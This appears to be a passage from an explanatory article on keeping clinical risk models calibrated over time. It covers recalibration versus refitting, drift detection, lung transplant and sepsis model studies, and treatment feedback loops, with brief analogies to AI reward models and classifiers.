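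3. Draw a random sample of the admissions with replacement, carry out each update on that sample, and use the updated models to predict the admissions that the draw missed. Repeat this many times.
4. Score the predictions, for example with the Brier score, and resample them to see how far each score could move by chance.
5. Find the update with the best score, then choose the simplest one whose score is statistically indistinguishable from it.

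Suppose that the Brier score is 0.0570 with no update, 0.0561 with a new intercept and 0.0560 with a full refit, and that chance alone could produce a difference of 0.0002. The test would recommend the new intercept, because the full refit improves on it by only 0.0001. Step 3 matters because a refitted model nearly always looks best on the patients used to refit it.

In simulations, the test's choices were generally sensible. It selected no update when nothing had changed, and either no update or a modest recalibration when only the case mix had changed. It selected a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common, and a refit when the risk factors' effects had changed. On the VA data, it was sometimes too conservative. Chance differences are large in a small batch of admissions, so most of the options look equivalent and the test selects the simplest one. Davis and colleagues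 found that some of these simple updates performed worse on later patients than a more complex one might have.

A follow-up study of 30-day mortality compared leaving the models alone, refitting them on a schedule, and following the test's recommendations. The test mostly recommended occasional recalibration. Following it produced better-calibrated predictions than either of the other policies. The algorithms also needed different updates at different times, so a single schedule would have suited some of them badly.

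Regular refitting can do worse than occasional recalibration because, although a refit can fix everything that a recalibration can, it adds more noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) isolated this effect by simulating patients whose event rate never changed. Every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than no updating did. When the simulated event rate fell, the intercept of the model that was never updated moved further from zero at each check, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. Quarterly Bayesian updating gave the best intercepts, but the other methods came within 0.02 of it, so updating the model at all mattered much more than the choice of method.

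For an AI company, this is an argument against routinely retraining a reward model every month. If people's preferences have not changed, each retraining adds noise that carries over into the assistant.

### A calibration curve that updates with each patient

The test determines how to update a model, but someone still has to decide when to run it. Davis and colleagues advised against relying on annual or twice-yearly updates, because calibration can worsen quickly at some times and hardly at all at others. *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020) describes a system for monitoring calibration continuously instead.

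Its first component is a dynamic calibration curve. An ordinary calibration curve needs a batch of patients, often a year's worth, and shows how often the event occurred at each level of predicted risk. A dynamic curve changes a little whenever an outcome arrives. The simplest version uses the calibration regression from earlier:

q = sigmoid(a + b × logit(p)).

Here p is the model's prediction and q is the curve's estimate of the true risk for patients with that prediction. At the start a is 0 and b is 1, so q equals p. When a patient's outcome y arrives (1 for kidney injury, 0 for none), online gradient descent adjusts both numbers:

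a ← a + η(y − q)

b ← b + η(y − q) × logit(p).

The step size η is small, say 0.01. This example tracks only a, for patients with a predicted risk of 10%. Each patient who stays well lowers a by 0.001, and each who develops kidney injury raises it by 0.009. If one patient in ten is injured, these steps cancel out and the curve doesn't move. If the true rate has dropped to one in twenty, every twenty patients lower a by about 0.01, and the curve falls until it predicts a risk of about 5% for these patients.

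The same method can update more flexible curves, whose extra terms can show when a model is well calibrated for low-risk patients but not for high-risk ones. Larger update steps let the curve follow a change more quickly, but also make it jump more after a few unusual patients. The procedure needs only the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes, so a hospital could use it on a model bought from a company that keeps the code secret.

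### Raising the alarm

For each patient, the gap between p and q estimates how miscalibrated the model is at that level of risk. The detector tracks these gaps over time to test whether a rise is real. A fixed rule, such as comparing this month with last month, works badly if the drift takes a year, while comparing this year with last year delays detection by months if the drift is sudden.

An adaptive sliding window avoids choosing the period in advance. ADWIN, a widely used version that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent values and lets it grow while nothing changes. As new values arrive, it tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the two averages differ by more than

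ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / 2m), where m = n₀n₁ / n,

it discards the older part. The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ caps the probability of a false alarm at each step. A drift detector sounds an alarm if the error is larger in the newer part, and ignores a split where the model's calibration has improved.

The formula is cautious because it assumes the values vary as much as possible. With 5,000 patients on each side and δ at 0.05, the averages must differ by 5.2 percentage points to signal a change, which is too large a threshold to be useful for a condition with an incidence of 6 or 7%. Practical versions use the measured variance and can detect much smaller changes. The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the values are independent, but gaps taken from a single moving curve are not, because one patient's outcome shifts the curve for the next. The false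 alarm rate therefore has to be checked in simulations as well as calculated.

Davis's system detected drift accurately in simulations and in case studies with real patients. When it signals drift, it also recommends a window of recent data for the update. In the simulations, most of the data in those windows came from after the drift had begun. Older data weaken the correction. If half the patients in an update come from before a sudden change, a new intercept will correct only about half of the error.

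A window with too little data also causes problems. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes this trade-off for models of survival in hospital patients with COVID-19, whose care was changing within months. The researchers chose a sliding window of the latest 2,000 patients, based partly on formulas for how much data a regression needs. An adaptive window is more flexible, but someone should still check that it contains enough data for the planned update.

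### How long detection takes

The rate at which outcomes accumulate limits how quickly any detector can find drift. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 7.7% and the true rate drops at once to 6.2%, the full change in the VA data. In the next 400 admissions, the model predicts 31 cases and about 25 occur, a difference that could easily be chance. In 4,000 admissions, it predicts 308 and about 248 occur. Chance typically moves that count by about 15, so a gap of 60 is hard to attribute to chance. A national hospital system would pass 4,000 admissions quickly, but a small hospital might need most of a year.

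If the drop were half as large, detecting it would take about four times as many admissions. Slow drift therefore goes unnoticed longer than sudden drift, though it does less harm at first.

Calibration is hardest to check when the outcome is rare. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model on new data takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. Kidney injury occurred in 6.2% of admissions, so reaching that number would take about 1,600 to 3,200 admissions. If one in 1,000 requests to an intent classifier is harmful, someone would have to label 100,000 to 200,000 randomly chosen messages. Comparisons between two responses need fewer labels because neither outcome is rare.

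### Drift in German hospitals

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for drift at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes, using records of about 190,000 and 181,000 cases. For each hospital, they trained separate neural networks to predict kidney injury, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and delirium, then tested them on data from later years, up to 2021.

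Discrimination held steady everywhere, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. One possible reason is that sepsis and delirium were rarer. They affected between 1% and 2.5% of patients, while kidney injury affected 16% at one hospital and 23% at the other, so the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium were bound to be noisier. Another possible reason is that the researchers identified kidney injury from standard clinical criteria, but took sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that staff enter when a patient goes home. Coding habits can change even when the patients don't, and mislabelled cases had already limited which years the researchers could use.

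The shifts made no detectable difference to net benefit at the thresholds the researchers cared about. This suggests the miscalibration was not value-relevant, though with so few cases of sepsis and delirium, the statistical test could have missed a modest loss. Still, a hospital that treated every calibration alarm as an emergency would have gained little here for its effort. After an alarm, it would be better to check how many decisions the drift has changed.

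### Broken data feeds

*Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that good validation results before release offer limited protection. Calibration worsened earlier than discrimination, and by more. The decline was most closely associated with data problems: more missing inputs, late results, and changes in which measurements were available. These problems often appeared before calibration worsened. Changes in patient demographics and in how common the outcome was had weaker and less consistent associations with the decline.

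That seems to conflict with the VA studies, where the overestimates grew as events became rarer. Part of the difference may be that Davis assembled records after late laboratory results had arrived, while a live model has to predict with whatever is in the record at the time. Both kinds of drift could easily occur at the same hospital.

The cause of the drift matters because recalibration can hide a fault. If a software update stops creatinine results (a blood measure of kidney function) from reaching a kidney model, the model may start to underestimate risk. A new intercept would correct the average prediction and stop the alarm, but the model would still lack its most informative input and would give similar predictions for patients whose actual risks are very different. The right response is to repair the connection. Missing inputs are easy to monitor because counting them doesn't require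 outcome data.

### When outcomes are late or incomplete

Davis's system depends entirely on knowing what happened to the patients, which hospitals are well placed to find out. Kidney injury usually shows up in blood tests during the stay, and the VA can check whether a patient died within 30 days, though these outcomes can still be misleading.

One hazard is that deaths are known sooner than survival. If a patient dies on the third day, the outcome is known that day, but a survivor's outcome is only certain after 30 days. A monitor that used each result as soon as it arrived would count too many deaths among recent patients, making the model appear to underestimate risk. The monitor has to wait the full 30 days for every patient, so it takes at least that long to detect drift. The same precaution applies to an assistant if dissatisfied users complain within seconds while satisfied users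 take days to show their satisfaction.

Hospitals also find only the kidney injuries they test for, so a change in how often doctors order blood tests can look like drift, as it can with delirium. If doctors test mainly the patients the model has flagged, the outcomes become selective labels, and the calibration curve is most reliable for high-risk patients and least reliable for everyone else. Treatment prompted by a prediction can also prevent the predicted event, a problem that arises with sepsis alerts.

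Preference models usually have worse outcome data than hospital models. The company running one doesn't automatically learn whether a user's request was malicious, or which of two answers the user would have preferred if only one was shown. If it pays people to label a random sample and feeds the results into a dynamic calibration curve, Davis's methods should work much as they do in a hospital. Without such labels, it has to look for drift in the inputs and the model's scores, which can show that something has changed but not whether the probabilities are still right.

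## Lung transplant survival: how much of a model to update

In the United States, a patient's predicted chance of surviving the first year after a lung transplant helps determine who gets a donor lung. Officials also use it to judge transplant programmes. The prediction is part of the Lung Allocation Score, which came into use in May 2005 and was updated only twice in its first ten years, although patients were getting older and sicker and their care was changing. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) uses the national transplant registry to work out what would have happened if the survival model had been updated as often as every three months, and how much of it should have changed each time.

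### Updates from smallest to largest

Like EuroSCORE, the survival model is a logistic regression, with log-odds of

Z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ.

An update can change one number in this equation or all of them. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) reviews the options, which the table lists in order of size.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers estimated |
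|---|---|---|
| None | Z | 0 |
| New intercept | a + Z | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | a + bZ | 2 |
| Selected weights | a + bZ, plus a correction γx for a few predictors | 2, plus 1 per corrected weight |
| Refit | β₀′ + β₁′x₁ + … + βₚ′xₚ | p + 1 |
| New model | A refit with predictors added or dropped | 1, plus 1 per predictor in the new list |

Recalibrating with a new intercept, or with a new intercept and slope, leaves patients in the same order as long as the slope b is positive. It needs only the old predictions and the outcomes, so several hospitals can recalibrate a model together without sharing patients' records. A refit keeps the list of predictors but discards the weights the model had learned for them.

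Bayesian updating, which Hickey and colleagues used for heart surgery, falls in between, because it re-estimates every weight but starts from the old values. A forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, sets how quickly old data lose influence. Before each update, the modeller divides the variance of the old estimates by λ, so data from k updates ago count λᵏ times as much as new data. In the long run, the estimates reflect about 1/(1 − λ) updates' worth of data, which is 100 for λ = 0.99 and 10 for λ = 0.9.

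### The closed testing procedure

Someone who tried every update and kept any that was statistically significant would change the model too often, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, avoid this by testing the largest update first:

1. Refit the model on the new data. If the refit doesn't fit significantly better than the original, keep the original and stop.
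2. Compare the refit with the original plus a new intercept. If the refit isn't significantly better, adopt the new intercept and stop.
3. Compare the refit with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise adopt the refit.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. Its statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, and the cutoff comes from a chi-square distribution with p + 1 degrees of freedom in step 1, p in step 2 and p − 1 in step 3. The procedure changes the model only if step 1 is significant, so the chance of altering a model that was fine stays near the chosen 5%. In Vergouwe and colleagues' simulations, this chance was between 5% and 8%, and highest in the smallest samples.

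One of their examples is a seven-predictor model that estimates the probability that a prostate cancer is too slow-growing to matter. Its developers used data on patients from two hospitals, 20% of whom had such a cancer. Among 278 men diagnosed through screening, 49% did. The statistic was 326 at step 1, far above the cutoff of 15.5, and 7.3 at step 2, below the cutoff of 14.1, so the procedure stopped there and updated only the intercept. It added 2.58 to the intercept, which multiplies every man's odds of having a slow-growing cancer by about 13. A refitted model would also have beaten the original, but it overfitted, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients.

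A change in how often the outcome occurs doesn't always call for a new intercept. Another model, which predicted death after brain injury, was developed from trials in which 24% of patients died, and was then applied to new patients, of whom 34% died. The intercept correction was only −0.01, because the new patients were worse off in ways the model already took into account. Some weights were different for the new patients, however, and with 822 of them the procedure selected a refit.

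### Twenty-four quarters of transplants

Schnellinger and colleagues began with 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. They fitted a logistic regression with the allocation score's eight predictors, including age, kidney function and how far the patient could walk in six minutes. Some predictors have several categories, so refitting the model requires estimating 15 numbers. They then updated the model on each quarter's patients from 2010 to 2015 and tested it on the next quarter's. This period had 10,948 transplants and a mortality of 13.2%, with an average of 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter.

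The table compares updating every quarter on that quarter's data alone with updating every quarter on the latest eight quarters.

| Strategy | Brier score, 1 quarter | AUC, 1 quarter | Slope, 1 quarter | Brier score, 8 quarters | AUC, 8 quarters | Slope, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.803 |
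| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.917 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

Forecasting 13.2% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.115. The differences between the models' scores are small, but the model that was never updated did worse than this baseline and the recalibrated ones did slightly better. With an AUC of about 0.60, the model was poor at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so most of the available improvement came from correcting the average forecast.

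Quarterly refitting made the model's predictions far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.021. At that slope, if the refitted model gave one patient 20 times another's odds of dying, the true odds were on average only about 6% higher. Refitting every two years raised the slope to 0.570, because each refit had more new data. Recalibration, by contrast, worked best when it was frequent, and by most measures its calibration was worse at two-year intervals.

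### Why refitting failed

An update helps if the error it removes is larger than the noise it adds. For logistic regression, the noise is easy to approximate. If an update estimates k numbers from n patients with an event rate of p, chance adds an average squared error to their log-odds of about

k / (n × p × (1 − p)).

For one quarter of transplants, the denominator is 456 × 0.133 × 0.867, or about 53. A new intercept has k = 1, so its standard error is √(1/53), about 0.14. With an error of that size, the model would predict a true risk of 13% as about 12% or 15%. A refit has k = 15, so its typical error is √(15/53), about 0.53. The model would then predict the same 13% risk as about 8% or 21%.

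The error to correct was about 0.35, the difference in log-odds between a mortality of 17.8% and one of 13.2% (or somewhat more, if the later patients were sicker). A new intercept reduced the error to 0.14, while a refit increased it to 0.53. With eight quarters of data, the refit's typical error falls to about 0.19, which fits its recovery in the table.

The formula underestimates how badly refits perform on very small samples. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, so the refit could not estimate that predictor's weight. If three patients in a quarter have a rare feature and all of them survive, the best-fitting weight is minus infinity, and the software reports a huge negative number. The next patient with that feature gets a predicted risk of almost zero. A few predictions like this could explain a slope as low as 0.021.

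The closed testing procedure should have prevented such refits, but it selected a refit in five of the 24 quarters. It selected a new intercept and slope in four, a new intercept alone in three, and no change in twelve. It seems to have made two kinds of mistake. Step 1 tests for a change in any of 15 numbers, so it often misses a change in just one. If only the intercept had moved, by 0.35, a test of the intercept alone would have detected the change in about 70% of quarters, and step 1 in fewer than 30%. When step 1 does give a significant result in such a small sample, it is often because that quarter's patients were unusual, which is when a refit is least trustworthy. With two quarters of data per update, the procedure selected no refits and the slope was 0.766. With four quarters, it selected five again and the slope fell to 0.572.

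By the formula above, estimating a new intercept for an intent classifier to within a standard error of 0.14 would take about 53 harmful messages. If one in 1,000 messages is harmful, finding that many would take about 53,000 random messages. Estimating a reward model's slope equally precisely would take about 270 independent comparisons between responses whose scores differ by 1. The formula can't be used to estimate how many labels a full retraining needs, because a neural network's weights don't each add noise in the way the formula assumes.

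### Recent data or enough data

A longer window reduces noise but includes patients from earlier years. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if mortality is changing steadily, a model fitted to five years of data is calibrated to the middle of those years, not to the present.

Combining the error from old data with the error from chance gives an estimate of the best window length for the transplant model. If the fall of 0.35 was steady, the log-odds of death dropped by about 0.02 a quarter, and an intercept would typically be wrong by 0.14 with a window of one quarter, 0.08 with four and 0.10 with eight. Schnellinger and colleagues' results agree with this, though the differences are small. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which compares observed with predicted deaths in groups of patients at similar risk,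 was 29.3 for intercept updates with one quarter of data, 25.6 with four and 31.6 with eight (lower is better).

It also makes sense to fit different parts of the model to data from different time windows. Jenkins and colleagues describe a method that estimates the weights from all the data, to keep them stable, and then re-estimates the baseline from a recent period.

Waiting for outcomes makes the data even older. Schnellinger and colleagues' study used patients from early 2010 to update the model for patients in spring 2010, although the first group's one-year survival wasn't known until 2011. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* criticises this design as too optimistic. The design probably doesn't change the ranking of the strategies, because with a drift of 0.02 a quarter, an extra year's delay would add an error of only about 0.08.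 The delay could matter a great deal for an outcome that changes faster.

Even a huge sample can be a poor guide if it comes from too short a period. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement, using 40 million ad views over ten days. Recalibrating on the latest six hours made calibration worse in about a third of cases. Chance can't explain this, because six hours contained at least 600,000 views. When Liu used the latest 12 hours, harmful recalibrations fell from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5, but they rose again with 24 hours. A sample of only 5% of the views, spread over 12 hours, achieved 88% of the improvement from using all of them. Perhaps people who see adverts late in the evening click differently from those who see them the next afternoon. An assistant's users also change over the day, as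 people in different time zones start and stop work, so a company should spread its labels over at least a full cycle of use. Little of this miscalibration affected profits, though, since recalibration never changed them by more than 0.3% in Liu's simulated ad auctions.

### Results from other models

The self-updating COVID-19 model is a good test of whether refitting works with more data. It predicts whether hospital patients in the New York area will survive for 28 days, and survival rose from 77% early in the pandemic to 89% later. The researchers checked calibration after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000, and updated the model whenever its predictions were off by more than three percentage points on average. Without updates, the average error was 11.9 points. Updating the intercept reduced it to 2.1 points, updating the intercept and slope to 1.6, and refitting to 1.4. Refitting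 did no harm here because the model had only six predictors and a typical window had about 200 deaths. But it was little better than recalibration, and its AUC was slightly lower. The researchers chose to update the intercept and slope.

Newer studies find the same pattern. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) studied a score that estimates whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year from answers to other questions. They fitted it to a 2015 survey of American high-school students and updated it for four later surveys. With 250 labelled students, a new intercept gave a better Brier score than a refit in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000, the new intercept brought the screening score close to good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refits. Strengthening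 the penalty that shrinks the refits' weights didn't help. A score fitted to the immediately preceding survey was not reliably better calibrated than the one from 2015.

In the 2021 survey, the old score was still well calibrated, and updates from small samples mostly made it less consistent. The simulations without drift in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* gave similar results. Even recalibration can make a model less accurate if the sample is small enough. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known and tested neural networks that predict outcomes from tables of data. In one scenario, updating a network's intercept and slope on 100 patients raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. On real data, 500 local patients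 were enough to correct most of the miscalibration when a model was applied to a population with a different event rate.

A new intercept often suffices partly because changes in individual weights can cancel out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 risk factors had significantly different associations with death in different periods, after adjustment for the others. Yet a model fitted to earlier patients still ranked later ones well, its slope stayed near 1, and only its intercept was clearly off.

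*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of ways to keep clinical models accurate over time. All 11 studies that examined calibration reported that it got worse, while only three of the 12 that examined discrimination reported a loss. Every kind of update generally preserved calibration, and refitting a model often did no better than recalibrating it, but the updates did not always preserve discrimination. Thirteen of the studies used logistic regression and only two used neural networks, so the review is weak evidence about reward models.

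### When a new intercept isn't enough

The evidence supports making the smallest update that corrects the observed error. If predictions are consistently too high or too low, the intercept should change. If they are also too extreme, the slope should change as well. If neither is true, the model needs no update. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) gives similar advice, and adds that a model that ranks people badly may need a more extensive revision.

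With a large enough sample, noise is no longer a reason to avoid refitting, but the refit may still not be worthwhile. In Vergouwe and colleagues' brain injury example, the evidence for a refit became statistically significant at around 620 patients, of whom about 210 would have died, but the refit raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85.

Refitting helps more when the predictors' effects have changed enough to worsen the ranking. All three studies in Guo and colleagues' review that reported a loss of discrimination used data from the same Boston hospital, which had changed its record-keeping system. Refitting on the previous year's data protected the models there, as did having clinicians group the old and new codes by meaning. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three repeatedly recalibrated models of surgical outcomes for ten years. Their calibration recovered or held steady, but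 the models of death and pneumonia never regained their original accuracy. Recalibrating a reward model has the same limit, because it can't change which response the model scores higher.

A new predictor also calls for more than recalibration. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a treatment that became available after the original model was finished. Treated patients were at lower risk than untreated ones with the same risk factors, and changing the intercept could not separate the two groups. In one version, recalibrated models had calibration intercepts between −0.25 and −0.33, while refits and Bayesian updates stayed within 0.02 of zero. When the treatment also went to a small group of patients with another illness, there were often too few of them to refit the model. In one set of simulations, a refit was possible in only 5% to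 32% of datasets, depending on the quarter. Bayesian updating worked well even then, because it could use the old weights and estimate the new one cautiously.

The same researchers also tested the methods on British records of COVID-19 deaths, where a new intercept did worse than no update. They set it using data from August to October 2020, when few people were dying, and applied it to the following winter. The updated model's calibration intercept was then 3.16, or about 24 deaths for every one predicted, compared with 0.56 without any update. The refitted and Bayesian models were almost perfectly calibrated that winter, probably because they included local infection rates as a predictor. By the following spring, the original model had the best calibration intercept, so no method was best throughout.

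A model that needs refitting may not need it often. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a later study in which Davis and colleagues applied their update test to a model of kidney injury after heart catheterisation. Over six years, the model needed one refit and two recalibrations.

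## Sepsis alerts: when treatment changes the outcome used to check the model

Earlier sections mostly treated a patient's outcome as independent of the prediction, but a sepsis alert is meant to change the outcome. Sepsis is easier to treat early, so hospital software scans records and warns doctors about patients at high risk. If a doctor responds with antibiotics and the patient never gets seriously ill, the model has predicted an event that didn't happen, and a routine calibration check counts that as an overestimate.

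### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model was a logistic regression that scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of American hospitals used the model, and that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

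Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test in 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set to fire at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of them. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one in every 38 patients flagged.

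Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

The model also had a fault that no choice of sepsis definition could fix. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection, so much of its apparent predictive power came from the doctors it was supposed to warn. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment began.

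### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. Each system tuned the model before switching it on, and the researchers collected data from then on. The old version kept running silently for comparison. For each system, the researchers found the threshold score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

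| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere (the old one's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84). But the thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. The last row matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the model is unreliable. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis at Michigan, not 60%.

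The AUCs also overstate the model's performance, because they use a single high score for each patient, while doctors receive alerts all day. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran an untuned copy on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each correct one. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. Wong and colleagues' equivalent AUCs were higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. This is probably in part because they pooled scores from the whole stay, so ranking the risky first hours above the later ones raised the AUC.

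### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing doctors the scores. They checked it against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual research definition and the one the model learned from. SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting. The Adult Sepsis Event is a public health definition that requires several days of antibiotics.

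The same patients produced 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under SEP-1 and 3,881 under the Adult Sepsis Event. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85. If the model's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated for Sepsis-3, a hospital that checked them against SEP-1 would have found an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.41, nearly as bad as EuroSCORE's after ten years of drift. (In fact the raw scores aren't probabilities at all, and a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.)

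Some definitions of sepsis also depend on what doctors do. When hospitals compute Sepsis-3 from records, they count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show sepsis and the alert will look correct.

Wong and colleagues admit that this could have inflated their results, but they found that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed since the new alerts began, and that doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old version. The steady rate is weak evidence, because alerts could create some cases and prevent a similar number of others. The silent tests, in which doctors never saw the scores, are more reassuring. The AUCs were 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 in Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals,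 both within the range that Wong and colleagues found.

### How recalibration can erase a useful signal

Effective treatment creates a harder problem because it can make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Alerts fire above 30%, so doctors treat all 1,000. Treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients develop septic shock instead of 400. An analyst who ignores the treatment finds an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.5 and fits a new intercept, which lowers the predictions to 20%.

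The next 1,000 patients are just as ill, but they no longer trigger alerts, so doctors don't treat them. Of these patients, 400 develop septic shock. That is 200 more than if the analyst had left the model alone.

The model now seems to underestimate risk, so the next recalibration restores the 40% prediction and the alerts. If the hospital recalibrates after every group, treatment will switch on and off indefinitely, causing an average of 100 avoidable cases per group. Frequent recalibration, which worked best for lung transplants, would only make treatment switch faster.

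In real data, the cause is easy to mistake for ordinary drift. If the example also includes 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, whom doctors correctly don't treat, their risk stays at 10% while treatment lowers the first group's to 20%. The calibration slope then falls from 1 to 0.45 and the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60. An analyst would probably conclude that the model was overfitted or that the risk factors' effects had changed. The drift detector and update test from the Veterans Affairs work wouldn't help, because both use the recorded outcomes without adjusting for treatment.

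Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) warn about this in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, calling it "updating away useful signals". They also found that the observed-to-expected ratio of a readmission model at Vanderbilt's hospital seemed to decline in the last year they studied. As with EuroSCORE, this could have meant either worse calibration or better care.

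Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such a model a "victim of its own success" in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. They point out that the models that prompt the most effective treatment may look the least accurate, so doctors may stop trusting them.

EuroSCORE did need a new intercept when its ratio fell, because surgery had become safer regardless of whether anyone used the score. In the sepsis example, the risk stays lower only while the alerts continue. If doctors will respond to the alert, a patient who asks about the chance of septic shock should be told 20%. But a doctor deciding whether to respond needs to know the risk without treatment, which is 40%. The same ambiguity arose with heart-risk equations and statins.

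An AI company could make the analyst's mistake with a classifier that shows a banner to users who seem at risk of self-harm. If the banner works, fewer of those users come to harm, and recalibrating the classifier on their outcomes could stop it from showing the banner to similar users later.

### How a harmful model can stay accurate

A prediction can also lead doctors to withhold treatment and so help bring about the outcome it predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with a good outlook. These patients have slow-growing tumours and don't benefit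 from radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, even though their tumours respond better to it.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have slow tumours and 1,000 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. When the patients with fast tumours stop getting radiotherapy, 200 more of them die, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model ranks patients better because the ones with a poor outlook now do even worse.

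The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that it now uses the model to treat only one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and goes to the one with the better outlook, the AUC can't fall. If everyone used to be treated, the other group, now untreated, is worse off. This is true however accurate the model was to begin with, so a good validation study doesn't rule out this harm. In the simulations, the harm occurred with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes along with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1.

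Under these assumptions only one group's treatment changes, so the direction in which the AUC moves shows whether that group gained or lost.

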